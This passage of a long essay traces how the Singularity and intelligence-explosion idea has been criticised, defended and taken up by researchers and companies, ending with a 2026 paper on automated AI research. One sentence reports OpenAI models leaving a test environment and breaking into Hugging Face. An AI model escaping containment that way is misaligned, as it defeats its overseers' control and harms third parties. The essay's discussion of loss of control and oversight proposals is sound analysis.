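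The journalist Erik Sofge argues more directly from the idea's origin in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* He suggests that people in power may ignore the Singularity because they recognise it as science fiction, proposed by a science fiction writer and described in the genre's language. His best evidence is that in fiction, the greatest achievement in AI happens by accident, while nobody is watching. In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), the world's first self-aware computer system grows from a scrap of code that the American government forgot to delete, which Vinge explains in a few paragraphs near the end. In *The Terminator*, the military system Skynet simply "got smart".

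Parts of Vinge's forecast do resemble these plots. In 1993 he wrote that computers and networks might "wake up", and he expected the decisive step to surprise the researchers who took it. Developers have instead built capable AI through planned and very expensive training runs, though the results have often surprised them. Vinge also borrowed directly from his own fiction. In 1998 he claimed that any clearly stated goal would become attainable, which Nielsen corrected. A character in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* had said almost the same thing twelve years earlier.

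Other evidence for the charge is now out of date. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), an opinion column, states that "The singularity is science fiction" because nobody had yet made a system that was even a little bit intelligent, and gives Apple's voice assistant Siri as its example. Sofge quotes Naam, a science fiction writer himself, as saying that researchers were only building better specialised systems. But a single language model can now write software, translate and help solve research problems in mathematics.

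Walton also writes, incorrectly, that Vinge came up with the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*. He had already presented it to a scientific panel in 1982 and in his *Omni* column in January 1983. He did not simply copy his forecast from the novel's timeline, in which the characters place the breakthrough in human intelligence around 2200. According to Brand, the afterword predicted the Singularity within its readers' lifetimes.

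The idea could be true even if it had come entirely from a novel. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1962, four years before Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. But he argued from a premise about machine design, which readers can assess without knowing any of the stories.

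George Dvorsky, a writer on futurism, defended the idea against Sofge in a debate with Naam, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* One of his reasons, the predictive power of speculative fiction, is weak because people remember the stories that came true and forget the rest. His other reason, that technology might escape human understanding and control, has to be argued on the evidence.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen judges the argument by the probability of its steps, so the idea's origin is irrelevant. He thinks a reasonable person could give the first step, artificial intelligence, any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. He believes nobody understands human thought well enough to justify a figure as low as 0.01. If an argument had three steps, each with a probability in that range, the probability of its conclusion could be anywhere from 0.001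 to about 0.73. That leaves plenty of room for doubt, but a doubter has to say which step is weak.

The charge of science fiction most weakens the event-horizon claim, because Vinge came to it through a difficulty in writing fiction. That difficulty may show only that superhuman minds make poor characters. Novelists need characters whose thoughts and motives readers can follow, but forecasters can often manage with much less, such as knowing which side will win.

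### Stross against his own readers

Walton's claim about readers is better supported. Stross complained in 2011 that readers of *Accelerando* were writing to him assuming he was a zealous believer. He answered them in *Three arguments against the singularity*, which opens by summarizing his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He admits he can't prove there will be no Singularity, and offers guesses about how likely it is.

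Stross's first argument is that superintelligence would have to develop from human-equivalent AI, which few people would want. Human intelligence is a product of human bodies, and it survived because it helped primates survive. People buy machines to do work, so designers would leave out the need for sleep, the laziness and the private motives. Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go. Conscious machines would also raise the question of whether switching one off is murder, and governments might restrict research on them, as they do with human embryos. He suggests building AI that treats its user's needs as its own, which he thinks would have no wish to make itself more intelligent.

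Stross's other two arguments are about ideas that often accompany the Singularity. He thinks that uploading a mind to a computer may be possible, but that it would provoke a religious war over the soul, and that a mind shaped by life in a body would probably keep wanting one. He also says that people could never test the idea that they already live in a computer simulation. He expects helpful machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

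Hanson, replying in *Stross on Singularity*, called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He pointed out that even if machines differed from people in all the ways Stross describes, we could infer little from this about when they will arrive, how fast they will improve or how fast the economy will then grow. A commenter on Stross's essay doubted that lack of demand would stop anyone from building a self-regarding AI, and could name half a dozen people, including themselves, who would build one at once if they could.

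Good's loop requires only a machine that can design better machines, and a machine built to serve can do that if its owner asks. AI companies want this service, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help with its research. Intending to build a servant also does not guarantee that it will obey, as OpenAI found when its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Stross was less dismissive than his opening line suggests. A comment under Hanson's post quotes him as saying he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was tired of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves "into AI heaven".

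### What the metaphor names

In a June 2004 talk, "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", the American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling criticized "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence,'" according to the Long Now Foundation's summary. He said that if people don't define their terms, they can easily "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed".

The joke is close to the mathematics. When d, k and the starting level are all 1, the growth equation for AI research gives a level of 1/(1 − t) at time t. That level is 2 when t is 0.5, 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99. At t = 1, the formula divides by zero. Economists who use the equation expect it to stop describing anything real well before then.

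Sterling identified the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as earlier events that had resembled a Singularity. The bomb was sudden and seemed to open a new era, LSD felt world-changing to those who took it, and viruses multiplied exponentially. By 2004, LSD had largely disappeared and the bomb had become one problem among many. But none of the three could design a better version of itself, so they are poor tests of Good's loop and better evidence that people overestimate how much a dramatic new development will change the world.

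Sterling's stronger objection is that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and the world faced a shortage of water. This counts against the bolder claims about accelerating change, because rapid progress in computing need not speed up every other technology. Sterling also expected that there would be several Singularities on different schedules, and that people who lived through one would find most of life banal. A partial transcript in ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling* records his view that the Singularity suits a novel, where its leftovers can bend the plot like the gods at Troy, but "makes very little sense otherwise".

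Brand had defended the metaphor five years earlier. He argued that a good metaphor hides what is distracting and brings out what is essential, here the question of what happens if technology keeps accelerating. But he also suggested that, just as a black hole stretches a falling traveller like taffy, accelerating technology might pull society apart, between those at the leading edge and those behind. This may be true, but the behaviour of black holes is no reason to think so. Brand also listed several possible triggers, including self-copying nanomachines, superhuman intelligence and an internet that suddenly wakes up, which supports Sterling's complaint that the word "singularity" names no single event.

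The term has become vaguer with use. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), a blog post on an article by Naam, says the definition had shifted over the previous few years, weakening the word's meaning. The company leaders who announced the Singularity in 2026 used the word even more loosely.

Vinge can answer part of the criticism. He defined the Singularity by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and in 1998 he said he meant that a simple model would fail, not that anything would become infinite. Scientists also use metaphorical names, such as "Big Bang", without harm, and Good made his argument without the word "Singularity". Sterling's point about "intelligence" is harder to dismiss, because a runaway process requires some quantity that keeps growing. Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity and the economists' measure of software efficiency are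 two such quantities, but both are much narrower than what most people mean by intelligence.

The event-horizon claim is weaker. The comparison with a black hole makes a failure of prediction sound like a single, definite boundary, but people already fail to predict share prices or next month's weather. Anyone who makes the claim has to say which forecasts that now work will fail.

Sterling took the underlying danger more seriously than his jokes suggest. He sympathised with those who wanted to restrain such technology, and said he worried about "human cognition becoming industrialized". He also thought Vinge had given science fiction a rich idea, and that it is better for a writer to be wrong in a fruitful way than to be right but dull.

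### The Rapture for nerds

The best-known insult to the Singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from a character in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. Shalizi's review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, describes the book as an anarcho-communist space opera about posthumans and conflict between intelligent species. The character is mocking people who, in the story, have turned themselves into something beyond human, whereas critics who repeat the phrase usually mean that the Singularity can't happen. MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion from 2012, Stross recalled him saying that he had picked it up elsewhere. Stross also described himself there as "a skeptic, not a hater", and said that uploading to AI heaven would be "kind of cool".

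Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, writes that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as Rapture images are in evangelical bookshops. The comparison appears in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. In American evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when God calls the virtuous to heaven, just before hell on Earth begins. Petrol stations in rural New Mexico, where Lanier grew up, displayed paintings of cars crashing as their drivers vanished in the Rapture.

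Lanier objects to the belief that humanity will soon become something more wonderful, though not to the hope that it will over thousands or millions of years. He argues that people who expect the Rapture at any moment have little reason to solve the problems of this life, and that people who expect the Singularity may similarly stop designing technology to serve humans. One small example he gives is Microsoft Word, which would automatically format text as an indented outline that the user then had to correct. Lanier thought such features made more work and served mainly to promote the idea that computers understand people.

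He also argues that the two beliefs "can never be verified by the living", because everyone would have been uploaded or annihilated. This is true of some versions of the Singularity but not of Vinge's, because living people could test whether a machine was smarter than they were.

Ten years earlier, in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Lanier had called the wider outlook "cybernetic totalism". He compared it to Marxism, whose greatest crime, he thought, was claiming to be the only complete way of understanding life. He thought both shared "a doctrine of historical predestination". Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* and agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections, that people should not dismiss subjective experience as unreal or unimportant. The predestination objection is more damaging to the Singularity, because Vinge wrote that the event will happen if it can, and Kurzweil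 maintains that his curve will continue even if one technology after another stalls.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made a more systematic comparison. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within this world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, whose writers are frustrated by the limits of bodily life. In these books, uploaded minds in a virtual world take the place of the resurrected in heaven. Geraci and Robinson name Moravec and Kurzweil as the main examples, and 4 Ezra and Revelation among the ancient texts.

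The likeness is weaker in Vinge, who expected a transformation, as Geraci's apocalyptic writers do, but did not share their confidence that it leads to heaven. In an excerpt that ThePrint published from a later book, Geraci distinguishes stories about the end of the world from apocalyptic belief, which also promises a better world that resolves the believer's alienation. Vinge predicted the end of the human era without promising that anything better would follow. He thought extinction was possible and saw a problem even in immortality.

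Stephens identifies a religious forerunner of the idea in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human intelligence to evolve towards an "Omega Point" comparable to the mind of God. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council in February 2026 also describes a religious pattern in stories about current AI, in which upheaval has to come before the new Eden.

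In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci points out that "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true", which, if the comparison is right, gives people a reason to doubt the latest one. Believers reply, he notes, that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real technological achievements. Both points can be right, because a bad record justifies a low starting probability, which evidence can then raise. Suppose one such vision in a thousand comes true, and somebody observes a result that is a hundred times more likely if this one is true than if it is false. The probability then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is still low but no longer negligible.

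Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the belief to politics as well as faith. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they describe chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now", and argue that much of the motivation for building it is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their practical objection that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined.

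Vinge's biological route to the Singularity, improving the human intellect, gives the comparison with eugenics some support. But he feared that amplifying individuals' intelligence might create a sinister elite, and the movements in the bundle have not shared a single set of beliefs. Some of the sharpest criticism of Vinge appeared in 1998 on the Extropians' own email list. The history of people's motives also can't show whether machines will be able to design better machines. The safety objection would be just as strong if the people building AGI had no connection with eugenics.

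The likeness to religion helps explain why the Singularity attracts people and why some of them believe in it so firmly, but it does not refute the idea. The wish to remain the most intelligent beings on Earth could equally explain why others reject it, without making them wrong. The comparison does count against confidence that goes beyond the evidence, so it most damages the strong accelerating-change claim, with its fixed curve and promised date. It also gives reason to be suspicious of the event-horizon claim when believers use mystery to avoid questions. It has little bearing on the intelligence-explosion claim, which depends on how quickly research gets harder.

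### Whether anything could refute it

Sofge calls belief in the Singularity a matter of faith because earlier predictions about AI failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, thirty years before one did. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, estimated in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. Sofge argues that Vinge and Kurzweil ignored these failures and set new dates. Stephens adds the much older example of the American historian Henry Adams, who derived a law of accelerating progress from society's coal consumption and predicted a decisive change in 2025.

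A participant in the 2012 discussion with Stross and Doctorow quotes a less flattering explanation for such dates, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that forecasters of utopia always expect to live to see it. Vinge's forecast was hardly utopian, but the last year in his predicted range is the year he would have turned 86.

The charge also fits Vinge poorly because he gave a window for his forecast, which will have failed if greater-than-human intelligence has not appeared by the end of 2030. He listed signs that would show the Singularity was not coming, and in 2007 he gave a public talk in which, as the Long Now Foundation puts it, he "challenges his own idea".

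If Vinge's window passes without a singularity, the broader idea could still be true, but people should be less confident in it. Someone in 1993 might have given a 70 per cent chance to a singularity within the window, 20 per cent to a later one and 10 per cent to none at all. Once the window had passed without one, their confidence that a singularity would ever happen should fall from 90 per cent to 67. A believer who moves the date without becoming less confident is doing what Sofge describes.

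Vinge made his forecast harder to check in 2005, when his talk at the Accelerating Change conference included a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end. People could then argue indefinitely about whether it had started within the period he forecast. Similarly, sceptics cannot refute the 2026 declarations that the Singularity has arrived if nobody said beforehand what would count as its arrival.

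The charge therefore applies most clearly to claims of accelerating change that give no dates, since a defender can always wait for the next technology to put progress back on the curve. The event-horizon claim could be proved wrong, but only after superhuman minds exist. An intelligence explosion is easier to test, because researchers can already measure whether AI's help with AI research is growing fast enough to sustain itself. Lanier's complaint applies more to Chalmers's version than to Vinge's, because Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI. Anyone who read him in 2010 could die long before his conclusion could be proved wrong.

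## Who has taken the idea seriously, and who has dismissed it

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians were some of the first organised believers in the singularity. They gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More co-founded in 1988, and the email list that hosted the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. They hoped to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, and several had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Superhuman intelligence appealed to them because it might make everything else they hoped for possible. This gave them a motive to believe in the idea, but also a reason to examine it years before most universities did. Their circle also included sharp critics such as Hanson.

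Yudkowsky came from that list. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about the Singularity sooner. At the time he assumed that a mind much smarter than people would also be morally wiser. Within a few years he concluded that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, including one its makers had given it by mistake. The institute shifted from speeding up AI to making it safe. Its members still expected an intelligence explosion, but they no longer took for granted that it would be good.

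### Kurzweil's readers

Kurzweil reached far more people than either group and, unlike Vinge, gave them a date by which they might live indefinitely. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), the journalist John Markoff traces Kurzweil's interest to the death of his father from a heart attack at fifty-seven. Kurzweil began to look for a way to bring back the dead through engineering. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is a software program for which "we have no backup".

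The believers met at the Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute ran from 2006. At the 2008 summit in San Jose, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity". One audience member was convinced that nobody would be able to dismiss the idea as irrelevant for much longer, but wrote in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that whether it would happen was "a slightly different question". Myers reported in *Machine Intelligence* (*Forbes*, 2009) that more than 800 people came to the next year's summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing.

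The summits also invited doubters, including Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who spoke in 2011. He predicted in *In the Year 9595* that the Singularity was ten years away "and always will be".

Some readers accepted that Kurzweil's future was possible but rejected his timetable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that people might build superintelligent AI and upload their brains within a century. He thought this was less likely than other technology enthusiasts supposed, and that it did not excuse neglecting war, poverty and climate change. His doubts about Kurzweil's dates did not stop him from later spending two years at OpenAI working on AI safety.

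### Why many researchers dropped the word

By then people associated the word "singularity" with Kurzweil and his ideas about immortality. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. A contributor to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a discussion among people interested in AI, describes finding the Singularity in a list of pseudosciences. The contributor dismissed the idea because an encyclopedia article was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, but still believed that people could build AI and that it would profoundly change the world.

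The Singularity Institute sold its name and its summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil co-founded, and in January 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided the term "singularity" because he thought people had used it in too many confusing senses and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air of techno-utopianism.

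The surviving terms, "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff", are narrower than "Singularity". People can discuss them without taking a view on uploading, immortality or whether the future is knowable. The change in terms affected the argument, because economists have since tried to measure the narrower claims. A sceptic could still call it repackaging, since most people who gave up the word "Singularity" went on believing in Good's feedback loop. The company leaders who announced the Singularity in 2026 revived the older word and much of the confusion around it.

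### The engineers and scientists of 2008

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a professional association for engineers, devoted a special issue to the Singularity. In the editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette mainly criticized the hope of living forever. He complained of a flawed grasp of neuroscience and of predictions that fell conveniently within the predictors' own lifetimes. He accepted that a machine could one day be conscious, but thought it might take 400 years, too late for anyone now hoping to escape death.

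The magazine also asked well-known figures for their opinions, which appear in a reposted version of *Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity*. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and listed the domed cities and jet-pack commuting of his childhood that had never arrived. Gordon Moore, whose law Vinge used for his dates, was also sceptical. He doubted that machines would match everything evolution had given people, including the use of their hands, though he admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way." Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about minds and machines, thought the Singularity might happen someday, but probably not for a couple of centuries.

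Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, gave the most developed argument against a runaway. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but he argued that exponential growth needs exponentially more matter, energy and time, and that intelligence depends on training and experience as well as brain size. These are early statements of the bottlenecks that economists now study. But the replies were far from unanimous. Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft, basically supported the idea, and the complexity scientist John Casti thought it scientifically sound and questioned only its timing.

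Much of the issue was about the brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan argued that the brain was far too complex for anyone to replicate soon. By his rough estimate, its quadrillion synapses each handle ten signals a second, for a total of ten quadrillion operations a second, a rate he expected supercomputers to pass within a decade. A Japanese machine did so in 2011 without producing anything like a mind, which supports Horgan's point that hardware is not enough. His stronger claim, that progress must wait until scientists decipher the brain's own code, is less well supported, because developers have since built capable systems without deciphering it.

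In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the extrapolation of exponential growth. Vinge, who had the last word in the issue, agreed that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment, but he stood by his claim that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly human-like AI would not arrive before then. He also expected change to be gradual, with no single moment of transition, and people to stay ahead of their machines by adopting the same technology in their own bodies.

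Fifteen years later, Hofstadter changed his mind because of how well the new systems performed. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said he found it terrifying that machines might overtake people within a few years, and that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned". The systems' performance is a good reason to withdraw his forecast of two centuries, but his alarm is no better evidence for a runaway than Moore's unexplained doubt was against one.

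### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, gave the most formal verdict of the period. In 2008 it convened a panel of leading researchers under Bart Selman of Cornell University and AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future of AI. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

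In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was equally sceptical of a coming singularity and of large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which they thought would help people judge how likely it was.

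The panellists' view deserves weight because they knew the systems of the day far better than most futurists did. They also remembered how often their field had overpromised, and according to the report, researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. But Horvitz and Selman give the panel's conclusion without its reasoning, so a reader cannot tell which step of Good's argument the members rejected. Slow progress is good evidence that human-level AI is not close, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once such AI existed.

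A 2012 reprint of the interim report included comments by Vinge and the computer scientist Itamar Arel. Arel thought the report reflected the frustration of researchers still waiting for a breakthrough. He warned that dismissing more radical scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions", and named deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as a promising approach. Vinge stressed where he and the panel agreed. He thought better tools for collaboration between people and machines were the most important way to secure a good outcome.

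In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman said that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt that progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Earlier programs could plan and reason only if someone supplied a description of the world. Deep learning began to supply it, using ideas from the 1980s with several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been holding AI back, which was also the view behind Vinge's dates. He added that the advance was unforeseen and that many researchers had already moved away from neural networks. However, the new evidence concerned perception, and no machine had yet shown that it could improve AI.

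### Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil's reply

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had his own reasons for pessimism, since he was funding a large programme of brain research. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, the week of the Singularity Summit. They thought the Singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted.

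AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience advances irregularly and runs into a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Copying a brain would require much of the same understanding, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. As for building from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially.

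Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, whose title Allen and Greaves's article parodied. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and will hold only until it fails. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas reliably even though nobody can predict the motion of a single molecule. The comparison is weak because nobody has derived Kurzweil's curve from the behaviour of inventors, as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules.

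Kurzweil's argument about the brain was stronger. He argued that if every circuit were designed separately, the full design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 million bytes, which he estimated could be compressed to about 50 million. The brain must therefore contain a great deal of repetition. This is a fair answer to the claim that every part is unique, but it doesn't show that people can understand the design soon. Short instructions can be extremely hard to decipher, and producing a brain from a genome also takes a living cell and years of experience.

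Allen and Greaves were probably too pessimistic about building AI from scratch, the route the leading companies have taken with large neural networks. Kurzweil overestimated how much reverse-engineering the brain would matter. Economists' measurements of how much harder ideas become to find lend some support to the complexity brake. As of 2026, Kurzweil's deadline of 2045 is still nineteen years away.

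### Into universities and companies

Bostrom gave the idea a place in academic research through the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. His *Superintelligence* examined how fast a takeoff might be and how people could control the result, and it reached readers who had no interest in books about living forever. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised it on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December the two of them and several others founded OpenAI, reasoning that if somebody was going to build such a machine, it should be people who took the danger seriously.

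The founders of DeepMind already took the idea seriously. Shane Legg had read Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and taken its forecasts of computing power seriously, and he wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, through which they met Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who had helped pay for the summits. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014.

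Some believers founded the companies that now lead the technology industry, and those companies tend to attract staff who share their expectations. The number of believers at frontier companies is therefore weak evidence that the belief is true, but it helps explain why the companies set out to automate their own research. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* notes that by January 2025 Altman was writing that OpenAI had begun to turn its aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

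Most academics remained doubtful for some time. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, remembers academics, people from industry and futurists as three distinct groups at a 2017 conference at Asilomar. A woman sat down beside him there and opened by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer (2026) explains in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that academics disliked such speculation because earlier promises had damaged the field's reputation and led to "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed.

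Some people discussed the idea for years without becoming more convinced of it. Hanson had been debating the Singularity for two decades when IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) asked him when computers would be as capable as the brain. He said it would take about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they did not.

### The paper of September 2026

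*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest sign of how far professional opinion has moved. Its 22 authors include Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Horvitz, who chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The paper traces the idea to Good and Turing, and its title uses Good's term.

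The authors define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Some of the 2009 panellists had asked for this kind of definition. The authors concentrate on a runaway driven by software alone. They estimate that once AI does research as well as human experts, at about today's running costs, one frontier company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

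Chan and colleagues then discuss what might stop the feedback, but they quantify only one obstacle, the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, which are above the threshold for a runaway, they calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that returns stay as high as they have been and that no other bottleneck appears.

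They are much less sure of that second assumption. They describe the evidence on computing for experiments as mixed. They have no measurements of which tasks will be hard for AI to take over or how much those tasks will matter, and no direct evidence of how much long training runs would limit the pace. They also think a shortage of data could slow progress in fields such as biology.

They find "a coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with the evidence, but give no probability for it and accept that AI does not yet help with research enough to set one off. They are more confident about automation, and expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that it will handle projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. They argue that the possible harm, including loss of control over AI and a concentration of power that no court or rival state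 could check, is large enough to justify preparing before anyone knows whether the explosion will come.

First, they want governments to collect information. Companies would report standard measures of how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. Outside auditors might test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. They also want governments to develop ways to slow an intelligence explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and tools for verifying international agreements. Finally, they want emergency plans, defences against misuse and legal safeguards prepared in advance, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They do not call for an immediate halt, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company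 except a favourite.

In 2009 Horvitz's panel suggested reassuring the public. The response seventeen years later is different largely because AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. New arguments for Good's feedback loop had little to do with the change. Still, the list of names is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors chose to take part and some work for companies pursuing automated research. A person can also sign a paper that calls an intelligence explosion possible while privately thinking it improbable.

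### Those who remain unconvinced

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, but he disagrees with them about where those networks are leading. He argues that language models learn from descriptions of the world, lack a working model of it, and cannot plan properly without one. He expects human-level AI to require several conceptual advances and to arrive gradually. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that follows his own approach, so he too has a stake in the answer.

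One of his arguments is that a language model's answer is more likely to go wrong the longer it gets. The model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that the error rate stays fixed and that the model never corrects a mistake. The argument is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI completes steadily longer tasks.

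LeCun's point about missing concepts is more serious. Chan and colleagues include entirely new kinds of AI among the advances that automated researchers might make, so even if language models are a dead end, they could still invent their replacement. But they would need deep new ideas to do that, and LeCun thinks they cannot have them. If he is right, coming up with such ideas is the hard-to-automate task that holds everything else back, and Chan and colleagues admit they have no data on this obstacle.

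Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, expects AI to keep improving but doubts that it will lead to a singularity. In a podcast interview in January 2026 he argued that no researcher has any reasonable prospect of building what he called "God AI", a single system with a supreme command of human language, genes, proteins and physics. A month earlier he had said that he expected progress to be much more gradual than people think, with nobody suddenly leaving everyone else behind. Huang sells chips to nearly all the competitors and has an interest in keeping regulators calm. His first argument doesn't rule out runaway self-improvement, which could begin with a system that is good only at AI research. Gradual progress is a real alternative to a fast takeoff, and he would be right to expect it if rivals kept copying one another's improvements quickly.

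Conitzer fits neither camp. He asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could, and it built a small one from scratch after a single request. He was struck by how smoothly this went, but points out that the result was far weaker than the system that built it, so it does not show that AI can design a better successor by itself. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, he joined a working group whose task was to list the conditions under which people should allow recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weak cybersecurity to making sure that AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe.

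Conitzer thinks the list varied so much because the members were imagining different events. In some scenarios the process fizzles out. In others it produces a stronger version of today's AI, or machines that run factories but reason in ways people can follow, or minds that people cannot understand at all. Only the last resembles what Vinge described. He notes that even Anthropic does not seem to expect it. In a June 2026 post that Clark co-wrote, the company said that self-improving AI would not immediately change how societies organise or industry produces things, because elections and drug trials would still take as long as before.

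## What surveys and interviews show about the divide

Most of the people quoted so far are known partly for their opinion of the Singularity, so they are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. Surveys also reach researchers who have never taken a public position. In the longest-running series, AI Impacts questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

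### The question about an intelligence explosion

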